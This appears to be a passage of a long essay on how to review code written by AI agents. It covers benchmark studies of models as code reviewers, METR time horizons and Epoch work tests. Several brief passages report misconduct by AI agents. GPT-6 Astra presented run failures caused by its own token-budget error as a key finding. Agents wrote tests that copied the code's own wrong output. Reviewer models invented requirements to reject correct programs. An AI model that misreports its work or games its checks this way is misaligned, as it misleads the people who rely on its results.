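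In 53 of the 140 misses, the test checked only that an error message had gone away, so any patch that suppressed the error would pass. In another 51, the bug report described what went wrong but not what should happen instead. The remaining 36 patches did what the report asked and counted as incorrect only because the human developer had changed more. Most of the 19 false alarms came from tests that were wrong even though the bug reports were clear.

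An executable explanation can also be correct but unhelpful. Django, a Python web framework, has two functions called `urlize`, one of which just calls the other. AutoCodeSherpa's explanation of a bug in `urlize` focused on the calling function. Its conditions correlated with the bug but gave a programmer no information about its cause.

### Rationales for a proof assistant

Some requirements are too vague to test. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* by Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. The program must return a score, a decision and a list of reasons. It must also follow good practice in the field, and its reasons must not sound accusatory.

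Murphy and colleagues propose that the agent justify its code with a tree of claims. The top claim is that the program meets Alice's needs. The agent splits this into smaller claims that would together imply it, and keeps splitting until each claim is specific enough to check. Software then tests whether each step follows logically and verifies whatever claims it can. Alice receives the rest as a checklist, and if every item is true, the program meets her needs.

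For example, this saves work in checking the requirement about accusatory language. The agent claims that the program can produce only seven reasons, and that none of them is accusatory. Another program can confirm the number by analysing the code, so Alice only has to read the seven reasons.

Alice also has to check that the formal claims express what she meant. In the researchers' sample, her requirements call for an integer score. The rationale, which the researchers produced with GPT-5.2, translates this as any real number, and the sample program returns scores with decimals. Software could prove that the program meets the translated requirement, even though it violates the original one.

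The researchers assume that the agent knows nothing reliable about the program or the user, so they treat its claims only as hypotheses. They are building support for these rationales in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal argument, but have not yet reported results. In a position paper on code with justifications, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) similarly want software to link each part of a justification to the code it describes. In their example, a server should accept only .png images. The program checks the file name but saves the file even if the check fails, so a justification that points to the check sounds convincing until someone traces what the code does next.

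### Asking a reviewing model to explain and fix

A model can also review code, and the explanation to check is then its reason for rejecting the code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short tasks, each with a correct and a defective program. The models had to judge, without running a program, whether it met its requirement. With one version of the prompt, the models gave only a verdict. With another they added an explanation, and with a third they also had to fix any program they rejected.

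Asking for an explanation or a fix produced many more false alarms. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5% when it also explained the verdict, and 73.2% when it had to propose a fix as well. Nearly half of the explanations for false alarms claimed a general error in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on requirements that the model had made up. Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict, and in almost all of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program while arguing that the program was correct.

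Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models and found serious faults in the benchmark. In MBPP, one of the benchmark's three parts, the test code defined the checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so eight faulty programs that the benchmark labelled correct were counted 46 times.

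Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. Then he looked for inputs that would break the remaining "correct" programs, concentrating on those a model had rejected, and found defects in 79. In 29 of 39 cases from one round of this search, a model that rejected the program had already identified the defect, so many apparent false alarms were correct warnings.

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
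|---|---|---|
| False alarms, Jin and Chen (average) | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| False alarms, Farrag, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| False alarms, Farrag, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Misses, Farrag, corrected labels | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Farrag treats the figures after stronger tests as the main result. The corrected labels may make the models look too good, because the search for defects concentrated on rejected programs and may have missed some in accepted ones. But faulty labels explain only part of the difference from the original study. With Jin and Chen's scoring, the newer models' false alarm rate rose from 14.9% to 20.3%, still about a third of the original rates. The models, their settings and the way Farrag accessed them had all changed, so Farrag cannot tell how much each change contributed.

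On the corrected labels, a bare rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 27, and a rejection with an explanation and a fix has one of about 17. Asking for the explanation makes the verdict slightly less informative, but it gives the programmer something to check. For example, the model Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the function on 35 and 21, showed that it would call itself with 14 and 21 forever, and fixed it by moving one value. A programmer can run the original function on 35 and 21, see that it never finishes, and then run the fixed version on the same input.

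The explanation identified the planted defect in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests. On the two strongest sets of tests, 85.1% of the fixes passed. If 10 of 100 programs were defective, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false alarms and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests.

Jin and Chen had been less impressed with their models' explanations. GPT-4o described the symptoms of a HumanEval defect correctly 98.2% of the time but named the right category of bug only 59.1% of the time. The category measure was strict. In one example, a loop for counting digits stopped when a number reached 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it called the problem missing logic rather than a wrong value. Farrag scored only whether the explanation identified the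 right change.

A reviewer can also use a proposed fix to check whether the original program was rightly rejected. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the fix on the same inputs. They overturned the rejection if both passed the tests and behaved alike, since the fix had then changed nothing that mattered, or if the original passed and the fix failed. On HumanEval, this reduced false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% but slightly increased misses. When Farrag repeated the procedure, it overturned 62 of 195 false alarms. In 64 other cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different results on a valid input, and the written requirement supported the fix in 57 of them.

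Running code helps a reviewer only if the reviewer runs the program under review. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra execute programs while reviewing them. The agent caught all 157 defective programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version, which showed that its fix worked but not that the original failed.

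A programmer should also test a fix before applying it. Of 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct after Farrag's search, 35 (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run.

These results come from short, self-contained functions with written requirements, and most of the defects were small, planted changes. Other models judged the explanations after being given the correct program and the planted change. The judging models did well on control cases, including explanations that blamed the wrong line, but no human checked their judgements. The recent models that Cuadron and Gupta tested did little better than chance at judging implementations, so success on planted defects may not extend to the mistakes models make themselves.

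### Errors that pass every comparison

All these checks look for disagreement, so they miss an error shared by everything they compare. Suppose an agent makes the junior's mistake of sorting dates as text to put them in order. Asked to describe the patch without seeing the request, the same model might well write that it shows the newest orders first. That description matches the request, so RETRACE would approve the patch. A different model would help only if it did not make the same mistake.

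Sun and colleagues left out the case where the code, description and specification all contain the same mistake. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (2024), which also compares generated code with generated specifications and tests, accepts that agreement among them increases trust but guarantees nothing. A proof has the same weakness if the model writes the specification itself, as in the benchmark introduced in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026). If the model misreads the task, it may write a mistaken specification and then prove that its code meets it.

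Running the date sort on 30/11/2026 and 01/12/2026 would expose the defect if the person or model writing the test takes the expected order from a calendar. A test whose expected order is copied from the code's own output would pass despite the defect. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) warns agents against this kind of copying in its instructions for reviewing their own patches, and calls it the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review. An agent that runs `page_count` on 20 orders, gets 3, and writes a test expecting 3 has recorded the wrong answer as the correct one. Farrag found a similar problem in an established benchmark, where the reference program that supplied the expected answers had the same defect as a program under test.

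The request may also be mistaken. If the shop's pages hold twelve orders but the task says ten, a `page_count` that follows the task will match its explanation, tests and specification, and customers will still see the wrong number of pages. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. Its example gives 4 for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The correct answer is 5, so a reviewer who relied on the example would reject a correct program.

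## Whether AI coding systems can be placed on the scale from novice to senior

Testing the claims in an explanation takes time, and few reviewers do it for every patch. With human authors, reviewers often use rank to decide how closely to check, so they read a senior's patch more quickly than a junior's.

People who ranked AI systems in autumn 2026 disagreed widely. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern". That month, the newsletter Latent Space tried out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and counted it among the "fully capable AI Engineers". In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, but called it bad at software engineering.

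By "intern", OpenAI means that the system can complete clearly specified research work when people direct it, even work that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the word describes the system's supervision rather than its skill.

### What a rank tells a reviewer

A rank sums up several facts about a programmer, which works because in people these facts tend to go together.

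People gain skills in a rough order. If the order were perfect, we could rank programming tasks from easy to hard so that anyone who solved one would also solve every easier one. Psychologists call such a ranking a Guttman scale. Real programmers only approximate this pattern, and researchers could not fully settle the order even for students' skills in tracing, writing and explaining code. Still, a reviewer who has watched a colleague rebuild the shop's payment system doesn't worry about whether that colleague can sort ten customer orders.

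Programmers who spend years on a team also learn details of its code, such as the fact that this shop assigns order numbers at random. They develop judgement about which parts need tests, when a request is a bad idea, and when a result is too odd to believe. Someone who has programmed for ten years has had plenty of chances to learn all of this.

A model gets its skills from text and from training on tasks that a computer can mark, rather than from years of working on a team. It may therefore learn them in a different order than people do, and it may learn them without gaining judgement or local knowledge.

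### From exam questions to tasks that take days

The first comparisons of AI coding systems with people used students' exams. In early 2022, James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex the questions from two tests in an introductory programming course. Its marks would have placed it 17th among 71 students.

An exam can't measure work that takes longer than an exam. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure that can. It comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can and uses their average time as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

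probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *k* sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds on 96% of one-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours.

The best public models have a time horizon of about 27 hours, according to METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The estimate is based on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

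Those people had about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes an earlier set of tasks, but they were new to the task. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

The hour figures are also rough. Of the 31 earlier tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon might really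 be about 4 hours or 23.

Claims that models have overtaken people depend even more on who the people were. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models directly with METR's testers, which produces the extreme figure in its title. If better motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes.

METR's results are therefore good evidence that models have improved very fast and now do long, well-specified programming tasks about as well as capable outsiders. Models surpassed novices on that kind of work some time ago.

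### Why no model met Epoch AI's standard

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. People graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

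*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests on tasks that include planning research projects, coding, analysing data and designing graphics. The model has to gather the context and use the tools that an employee would. Graders score its work by the share of items it meets on a rubric, which lists what they would expect from a human colleague. Epoch could hand a task over to the model only if it scored 100%. Every piece of work that scored 65% would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

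One of the October failures shows missing judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

METR and Epoch AI measured different things, so their results can both be true.

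| | METR's time horizon | Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Self-contained tasks, mostly in software | Regular tasks from Epoch's own work |
| Instructions | Complete, with clear criteria for success | The model must find much of the context itself |
| Human standard | Skilled people new to the task | Epoch's employees |
| Grading | Mostly automatic | By hand, against a rubric |
| Result reported | Task length at which half the attempts succeed | Share of requirements met, with 100% needed to pass |

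A model can come close on every task and still complete almost none. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 82%, but it meets all ten only 14% of the time. With twenty items, that falls to 2%. METR's horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail, which would be a poor record for a senior programmer.

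Epoch's choice of tasks also makes the result look starker. The group dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch retires tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will be those that models fail. "No task" therefore covers only the tasks still on the list.

The two organisations agree on one point about where models stand. Hong found that two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre, and METR also compares its agents with contractors.

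METR also found that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

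Figures from inside AI companies show a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index and compared them with the companies' own measurements of real work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolating to METR's scale adds its own error, but a factor of 33 is far larger than the uncertainty ErnestScribbler found.

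Code review is closer to Epoch's test than to METR's automatic one. A patch has to pass its tests, fit the code base, solve the right problem and leave nothing important out. A model that usually meets each of these requirements will still often submit a patch that needs changes.

### Whether models find hard what people find hard

METR's curve has the Guttman scale built into it, because it rests on the assumption that the longer a task takes people, the less likely an agent is to complete it. This holds over a wide enough range of task lengths, or the curve would not fit at all.

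Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rose steadily with human time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

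Many requests to a coding agent fall in the flat stretch. A reviewer who skims a two-minute change and studies a half-hour one may be right to, because the longer one has more lines to get wrong and may do more damage. But they shouldn't assume the shorter one was easier for the model.

Tasks that take people about the same time also vary a great deal in how hard they are for AI. METR found that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have ended the same way on only about 3% of the tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). GPT-5 was therefore fairly consistent on individual tasks, but the time they took people didn't predict which ones it would fail.

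People's skills are uneven too. An engineer who has never written networking code might fail every networking task in that range and pass all the others. But a colleague could predict this from the engineer's career, and the engineer would probably mention the gap. A model has no career to judge from, so its gaps can be in unexpected areas.

AI systems are also uneven within software work. OpenAI measured its agents on its own research work in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they passed 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, the programs that run a finished model for its users. A manager would probably expect an engineer who did well on the first two kinds of work to fail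 less often on the third.

Differences between whole fields are weaker evidence against the human scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, with 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A human could easily have the same profile, since a good mathematician need not be an equally good programmer. The figures do show that a model's overall rank is a poor guide to how well it writes code.

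A model's success on hard tasks thus supports only a limited conclusion about easier ones. A model that completes day-long programming tasks will probably get most small ones right, but one impressive patch is little reason to trust the next patch of a different kind. The model's record on similar tasks in the same code base is a better guide.

### A senior on the first day, or a junior without context

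Three programmers have offered descriptions that separate skill from the other things a rank implies.

In *The Robot is not a Junior Developer*, Kristian Dupont considers "well-read junior" out of date and compares the model to a talented senior developer who is always on the first day with the team. Experienced engineers who join a project study its structure and try to infer its conventions, but their first pull requests still need correcting. They assume that the team follows the usual standards and that the patterns they see are intentional, and they are often wrong about both. A pattern may reflect a decision that the team reversed last week. The real rules are in old commits, chat threads and people's memories, and a human absorbs them over time.

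The function that sorted by order number to put the newest orders first contains this kind of mistake. A senior programmer could easily have written it on their first day at a shop that numbers its orders at random. A reviewer would find the problem by asking what the author knew about order numbers, not whether the author was good enough to sort a list.

Justin Skycak still uses the word "junior" in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*. Skycak thinks models can help with brainstorming and with building things that somebody has already fully specified. The work between those two stages is turning a loose idea into a precise plan. Skycak estimates that this makes up 99% of the job at a senior enough level, and much of the knowledge it takes is not public. Without constant coaching, a skilled junior may deliver something that works technically and believe it went well, without noticing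 that it doesn't solve the problem.

Dupont and Skycak agree that the model lacks context but disagree about whether supplying it would be enough. Dupont's account implies that good notes should produce senior work, while Skycak's implies that the model would still miss the core of the problem. Epoch's October round gives Skycak some support. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. Recognizing that a token budget is too small also requires no inside knowledge of Epoch.

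Skycak also doubts that models can reliably build even fully specified software, and says that they struggle with logic unlike that of other code bases. METR's results make the first claim hard to maintain for the models of late 2026. Skycak may still be right about unfamiliar logic, and OpenAI's inference software could be an example.

Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, gives another reason why a capable model might not act like a senior. *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* begins with a request for a command-line calculator. Most people who asked for one would be annoyed if the agent also built a test suite, crash reports and a system for collecting usage data. But if the calculator will be released to users, leaving out the tests would be negligent. A senior engineer works out which situation the project is in and does what it needs, asked or not, whereas an assistant's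 first duty is to follow the user's instructions.

Telling the model to act like a senior engineer doesn't remove the difficulty. A top engineer who joins a company to lead a large project reads code and documents, talks to people and takes on small tasks before writing code for the project. As Yang points out, users would be surprised if their coding agent began by asking about partner teams and the organisation's priorities for the half-year.

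This changes how a reviewer should interpret an omission. When a trusted senior submits a patch without a test for failed payments, the reviewer may reasonably suppose that the senior considered one and decided against it. When an agent leaves out the same test, the reason may be that nobody asked for it. The agent might have written a good test on request, so the omission doesn't show that the test was unnecessary or that the agent couldn't write it. A reviewer of agent patches has to ask what the task needed as well as whether the submitted lines are right.

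### What becomes of a correction

Calling a programmer junior also implies that people expect them to advance. A junior who learns why sorting dates as text fails will remember the lesson and usually apply it elsewhere. They may well notice, for example, that prices stored as text also sort incorrectly, with 100 before 20.

A correction can reach a model through the current session, stored text or retraining. One engineer interviewed by Dong and colleagues found that an old bug can return even within a single session.

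Coding agents' memory features store text and add it to the model's input in later sessions. The programmer or the agent can write these notes, and the software either loads the whole file or searches for the parts that seem relevant. Dupont compares this to letting a student bring notes into an exam, which often helps more than years of study if the question is narrow and the notes cover it.

A correction works next time only if somebody wrote it down, the software loads it, and the model follows it. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, the correction would take effect about 73% of the time it was needed. Writing more notes doesn't necessarily help. Dupont warns that most of a long instruction file is irrelevant to any one task and may confuse the model, which tends to give most weight to the beginning and end of what it reads. This may partly explain why Böckeler's agents ignored standing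 instructions late in long sessions. Notes also go out of date, and a model may keep following a rule the team has dropped.

The wording of the note matters more than the wording of a remark to a junior would. "Don't sort dates as text" leaves out the prices, and it forbids something harmless, since dates written as 2026-11-30 sort correctly as text. A note explaining that text sorting compares characters from the left covers both cases. The model almost certainly learned that fact in training, so the note works more as a reminder than as a lesson.

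Every later session and every other agent on the project can use a good note, whereas a lesson taught to a junior programmer helps colleagues only if the junior passes it on.

Retraining changes the model itself. Dupont likens it to a long course of study, after which the student takes certain assumptions for granted, but says that current tools don't make it practical for a team that wants to teach a model its code base. The model's developer retrains it for everybody, and the results can arrive suddenly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

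No junior improves like that, and the improvement differs in kind. The new version may handle much longer tasks and still miss that this shop's order numbers are random. It may also make some of the old version's recurring errors less often and introduce others, so a reviewer who has learned where the old version goes wrong has to check whether the new one goes wrong in the same places.

Yang says continual learning would bring models closer to human programmers. A model would read the code, talk to people, take part in projects and slowly build up its own knowledge of the workplace. It would then face some of the same delays as a person, because nobody can learn from releasing a feature until they have released it.

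Until then, a correction is safest when it doesn't depend on the author remembering it. A reviewer who finds the date defect can add a test that exposes it. If the defect reappears on the order page, the test will fail, whether or not the agent has read its notes. The test will also catch the same mistake in a human junior's code.

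## How model errors differ in kind from a junior's misunderstandings

A reviewer who finds the date defect in a junior's patch also checks the monthly sales report, because the misunderstanding that caused one error has probably caused others. If an agent wrote the patch, that extra check may be a waste of time. The reviewer needs to know whether one error by the agent makes similar errors more likely.

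For a reviewer, two authors' errors differ in kind when they give the reviewer reason to expect different things from the rest of the code, regardless of how often each author makes errors. A junior's code may contain more defects than an agent's and still be easier to review, because the reviewer can use one defect to work out where to look for the others.

### How a misconception produces errors

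A misconception is a stable false belief about how code works. For example, many Java beginners use `==` to compare two pieces of text, a natural mistake because `==` works for numbers. For text, it checks whether both sides are the same object in memory, and two copies of the word "paid" can be separate objects. If a shop's program reads an order's status from a file and compares it with "paid" this way, it will treat paid orders as unpaid. A simple test may not reveal the problem, because Java stores only one copy of identical text written in the program itself, so comparing two such pieces works. But a teacher who spots the mistake once can predict it wherever the student compares text, and one explanation may correct it everywhere.

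*Synthetic Students* (MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues, 2024) draws on two large collections of student errors. In the first, which covers 37 million attempts to compile a program, comparing text with `==` made up 5.1% of the errors. In the second, which covers more than 22,000 submissions by 900 students, about 65% of off-by-one errors in lists went one place past the end, and only 7% went one place before the start. A teacher who knows these patterns can make a good guess about what a struggling student has done.

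Students also make many errors that don't come from false beliefs. The most common error in the first collection, at 33.1%, was mismatched parentheses, which are usually slips.

### What a short check can establish

In Python, `range(1, 30)` produces the numbers from 1 to 29. A junior who thinks that it includes the 30 might add up November's sales like this:

```python
total = 0
for day in range(1, 30):
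    total += sales[day]
```

The total leaves out the last day of the month. Suppose a code base has 200 loops of this kind, and compare the junior with two imaginary systems. One makes a mistake in 2% of loops, independently each time. The other makes a mistake only in the four loops that count down.

| | Junior with the misconception | System with independent errors | System that fails on countdowns |
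|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty loops out of 200 | 200 | about 4 | 4 |
| Chance that checking one loop finds a fault | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that checking ten loops finds a fault | 100% | 18% | 19% |
| After one fault, chance that another loop is faulty | 100% | 2% | 100% for countdowns, 0% for others |

A reviewer can detect the junior's misunderstanding by checking one loop. The system with independent errors passes a check of ten loops about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the reviewer would have to check 149 loops for a 95% chance of finding a fault. Both systems write far better code than the junior, but the reviewer learns much less about either from a short check.

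The two systems are equally reliable and equally likely to pass the check, but they differ in what a reviewer can do after finding a fault. If the system fails only on countdowns, a reviewer who realizes this can find the other three faulty loops by searching for countdowns. If the errors are independent, they share no condition that the reviewer could search for.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formally describe when a short check is enough. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts items into valid and invalid ones, as the concept of a haiku sorts poems.

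- *X* is the set of all items relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it.
- An interpretation *f* is a function from *X* to {0, 1}, which marks each item as invalid (0) or valid (1). The correct interpretation is *f*\*.
- *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, including their misunderstandings.
- A keystone *S* is a minimal set of items that only a person with the correct interpretation gets entirely right. In symbols, if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

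Keystones can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one poem is enough to reveal the mistake. School exams rely on this, and so does a reviewer who asks a junior one question about date formats.

The set of interpretations that models can have, *F*ₗ, may differ from the set that people can have, *F*ₕ. If *F*ₗ includes an interpretation that is right on every item in the keystone and wrong elsewhere, a model can pass the test without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. The tests would also be valid if models had some of the misunderstandings that people have and no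 others.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for potemkin understanding of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used each concept's definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models still misclassified 27.5% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

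In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. A person who could explain the scheme and tell that the word didn't rhyme would hardly have chosen it.

The researchers also looked at cases where a model had both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Its answers to further questions were only modestly better than when it had just defined the concept.

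The researchers also asked nine models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate session, to classify what they had produced. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which suggests that their answers did not come from a single interpretation of the concept. The rate ranged from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time but failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example meeting set requirements, so its errors may have been more stable, like a person's misconceptions.

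The experiment had no human comparison group, so the researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not have made such mistakes. But someone who knows what a haiku is can still miscount syllables, so some of the failures may come from poor execution rather than a non-human understanding of the concept. The models are about two years old, and none of the concepts came from programming. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between models' written analyses and their code in programming contests.

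The rates are therefore weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026, but the formal argument doesn't depend on the rates. A reviewer who hears a junior correctly explain that `range` stops before its endpoint can stop worrying about the junior's loops. To draw the same conclusion about an agent, the reviewer would need evidence that agents that explain `range` correctly also use it correctly.

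### Comparing the bugs in human and AI code

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) grouped 333 faulty functions written by three early models into ten patterns. In one task, OpenAI's Codex had to write a function that returns the options a program accepts on the command line. The function collected them correctly but then sorted them alphabetically, an unrequested step that made the result wrong. Tambon and colleagues think a human developer would rarely do this, but they did not examine human bugs. Several of their other patterns would be familiar to anyone who reviews juniors' code, such as misreading the task, missing an unusual case, and passing a function the wrong type of input.

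MacNeil and colleagues did compare GPT-4's errors with students', but GPT-4's were deliberate bugs that they asked it to put into working Java programs. Without guidance, 68.8% of its bugs were of kinds that did not appear in the first collection of student errors. When they gave it the students' error types and frequencies, this fell to 9.6%. The first figure exaggerates the difference, because 18.4% of GPT-4's bugs were off-by-one errors, which the first collection did not count, although the second shows that students make them too. The experiment also measured how well GPT-4 could imitate students, which may have little to do with the mistakes it made when asked to write correct code.

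Larger comparisons use static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) found fewer bugs this way in GPT-4o's solutions to Python coding problems than in people's solutions. On the hardest problems, though, GPT-4o sometimes introduced structural faults that the human code did not have. The human solutions also did best on the problems' own tests. Code with few static-analysis bugs can still give the wrong answer.

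Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, 2025) found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive than human code, with more unused elements and leftover debugging code, while human code had more problems that make it hard to maintain. They extended the work to 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, 2026). Each pair had a function from an open-source project and a model's version written from the original's short description. The models' functions had about half as many lines and branches. They were less secure than the human code in Python and Java, but in C the human code had more of the serious memory errors.

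Improta and colleagues attribute these differences to authorship, since both functions in a pair have the same purpose. But the human function belonged to a working project, where people may have revised it for years, while the model wrote its version once from a description of a sentence or two. Some of the missing branches may handle cases the description never mentioned, and a junior with only that description might have left them out too.

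One typical fault in the AI code was an unused parameter, an input that a function accepts but ignores. Reviewers should take this seriously because if a function for listing orders ignores its currency parameter, callers who ask for euros may get dollars.

Models also make some mistakes that look like a beginner's. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) analysed 86,726 AI-written programs that crashed or would not compile. Even the largest of the seven models they studied often failed to declare a variable or import a library. Most of the models were older, and none could compile its programs before submitting them. A coding agent usually can, so few of these errors should reach a reviewer. When one does, it is poor evidence that the model will struggle with harder parts of the task, because what is harder for people isn't necessarily harder for a model.

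These studies compare which errors people and models make, and how often. They give a reviewer a list of things to look for in AI code, but they don't show whether an agent that makes an error in one function will repeat it in the next.

### Packages that do not exist

Programs rely on packages, pieces of ready-made code that a programmer downloads by name from a public registry. Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this happened in 199,840 answers from five models to Python and JavaScript questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so open models have improved greatly while the best commercial ones have hardly changed.

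People get package names wrong too. The image library that Python programmers load as `skimage` has to be installed as `scikit-image`, and a junior could easily try to install `skimage`. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a programmer's own computer, a classifier flagged 21.7% of package names, including `skimage`, but half of the flagged names turned out to exist. Churilov had to correct an earlier count because it included names that were right for loading a package and wrong only for installing it.

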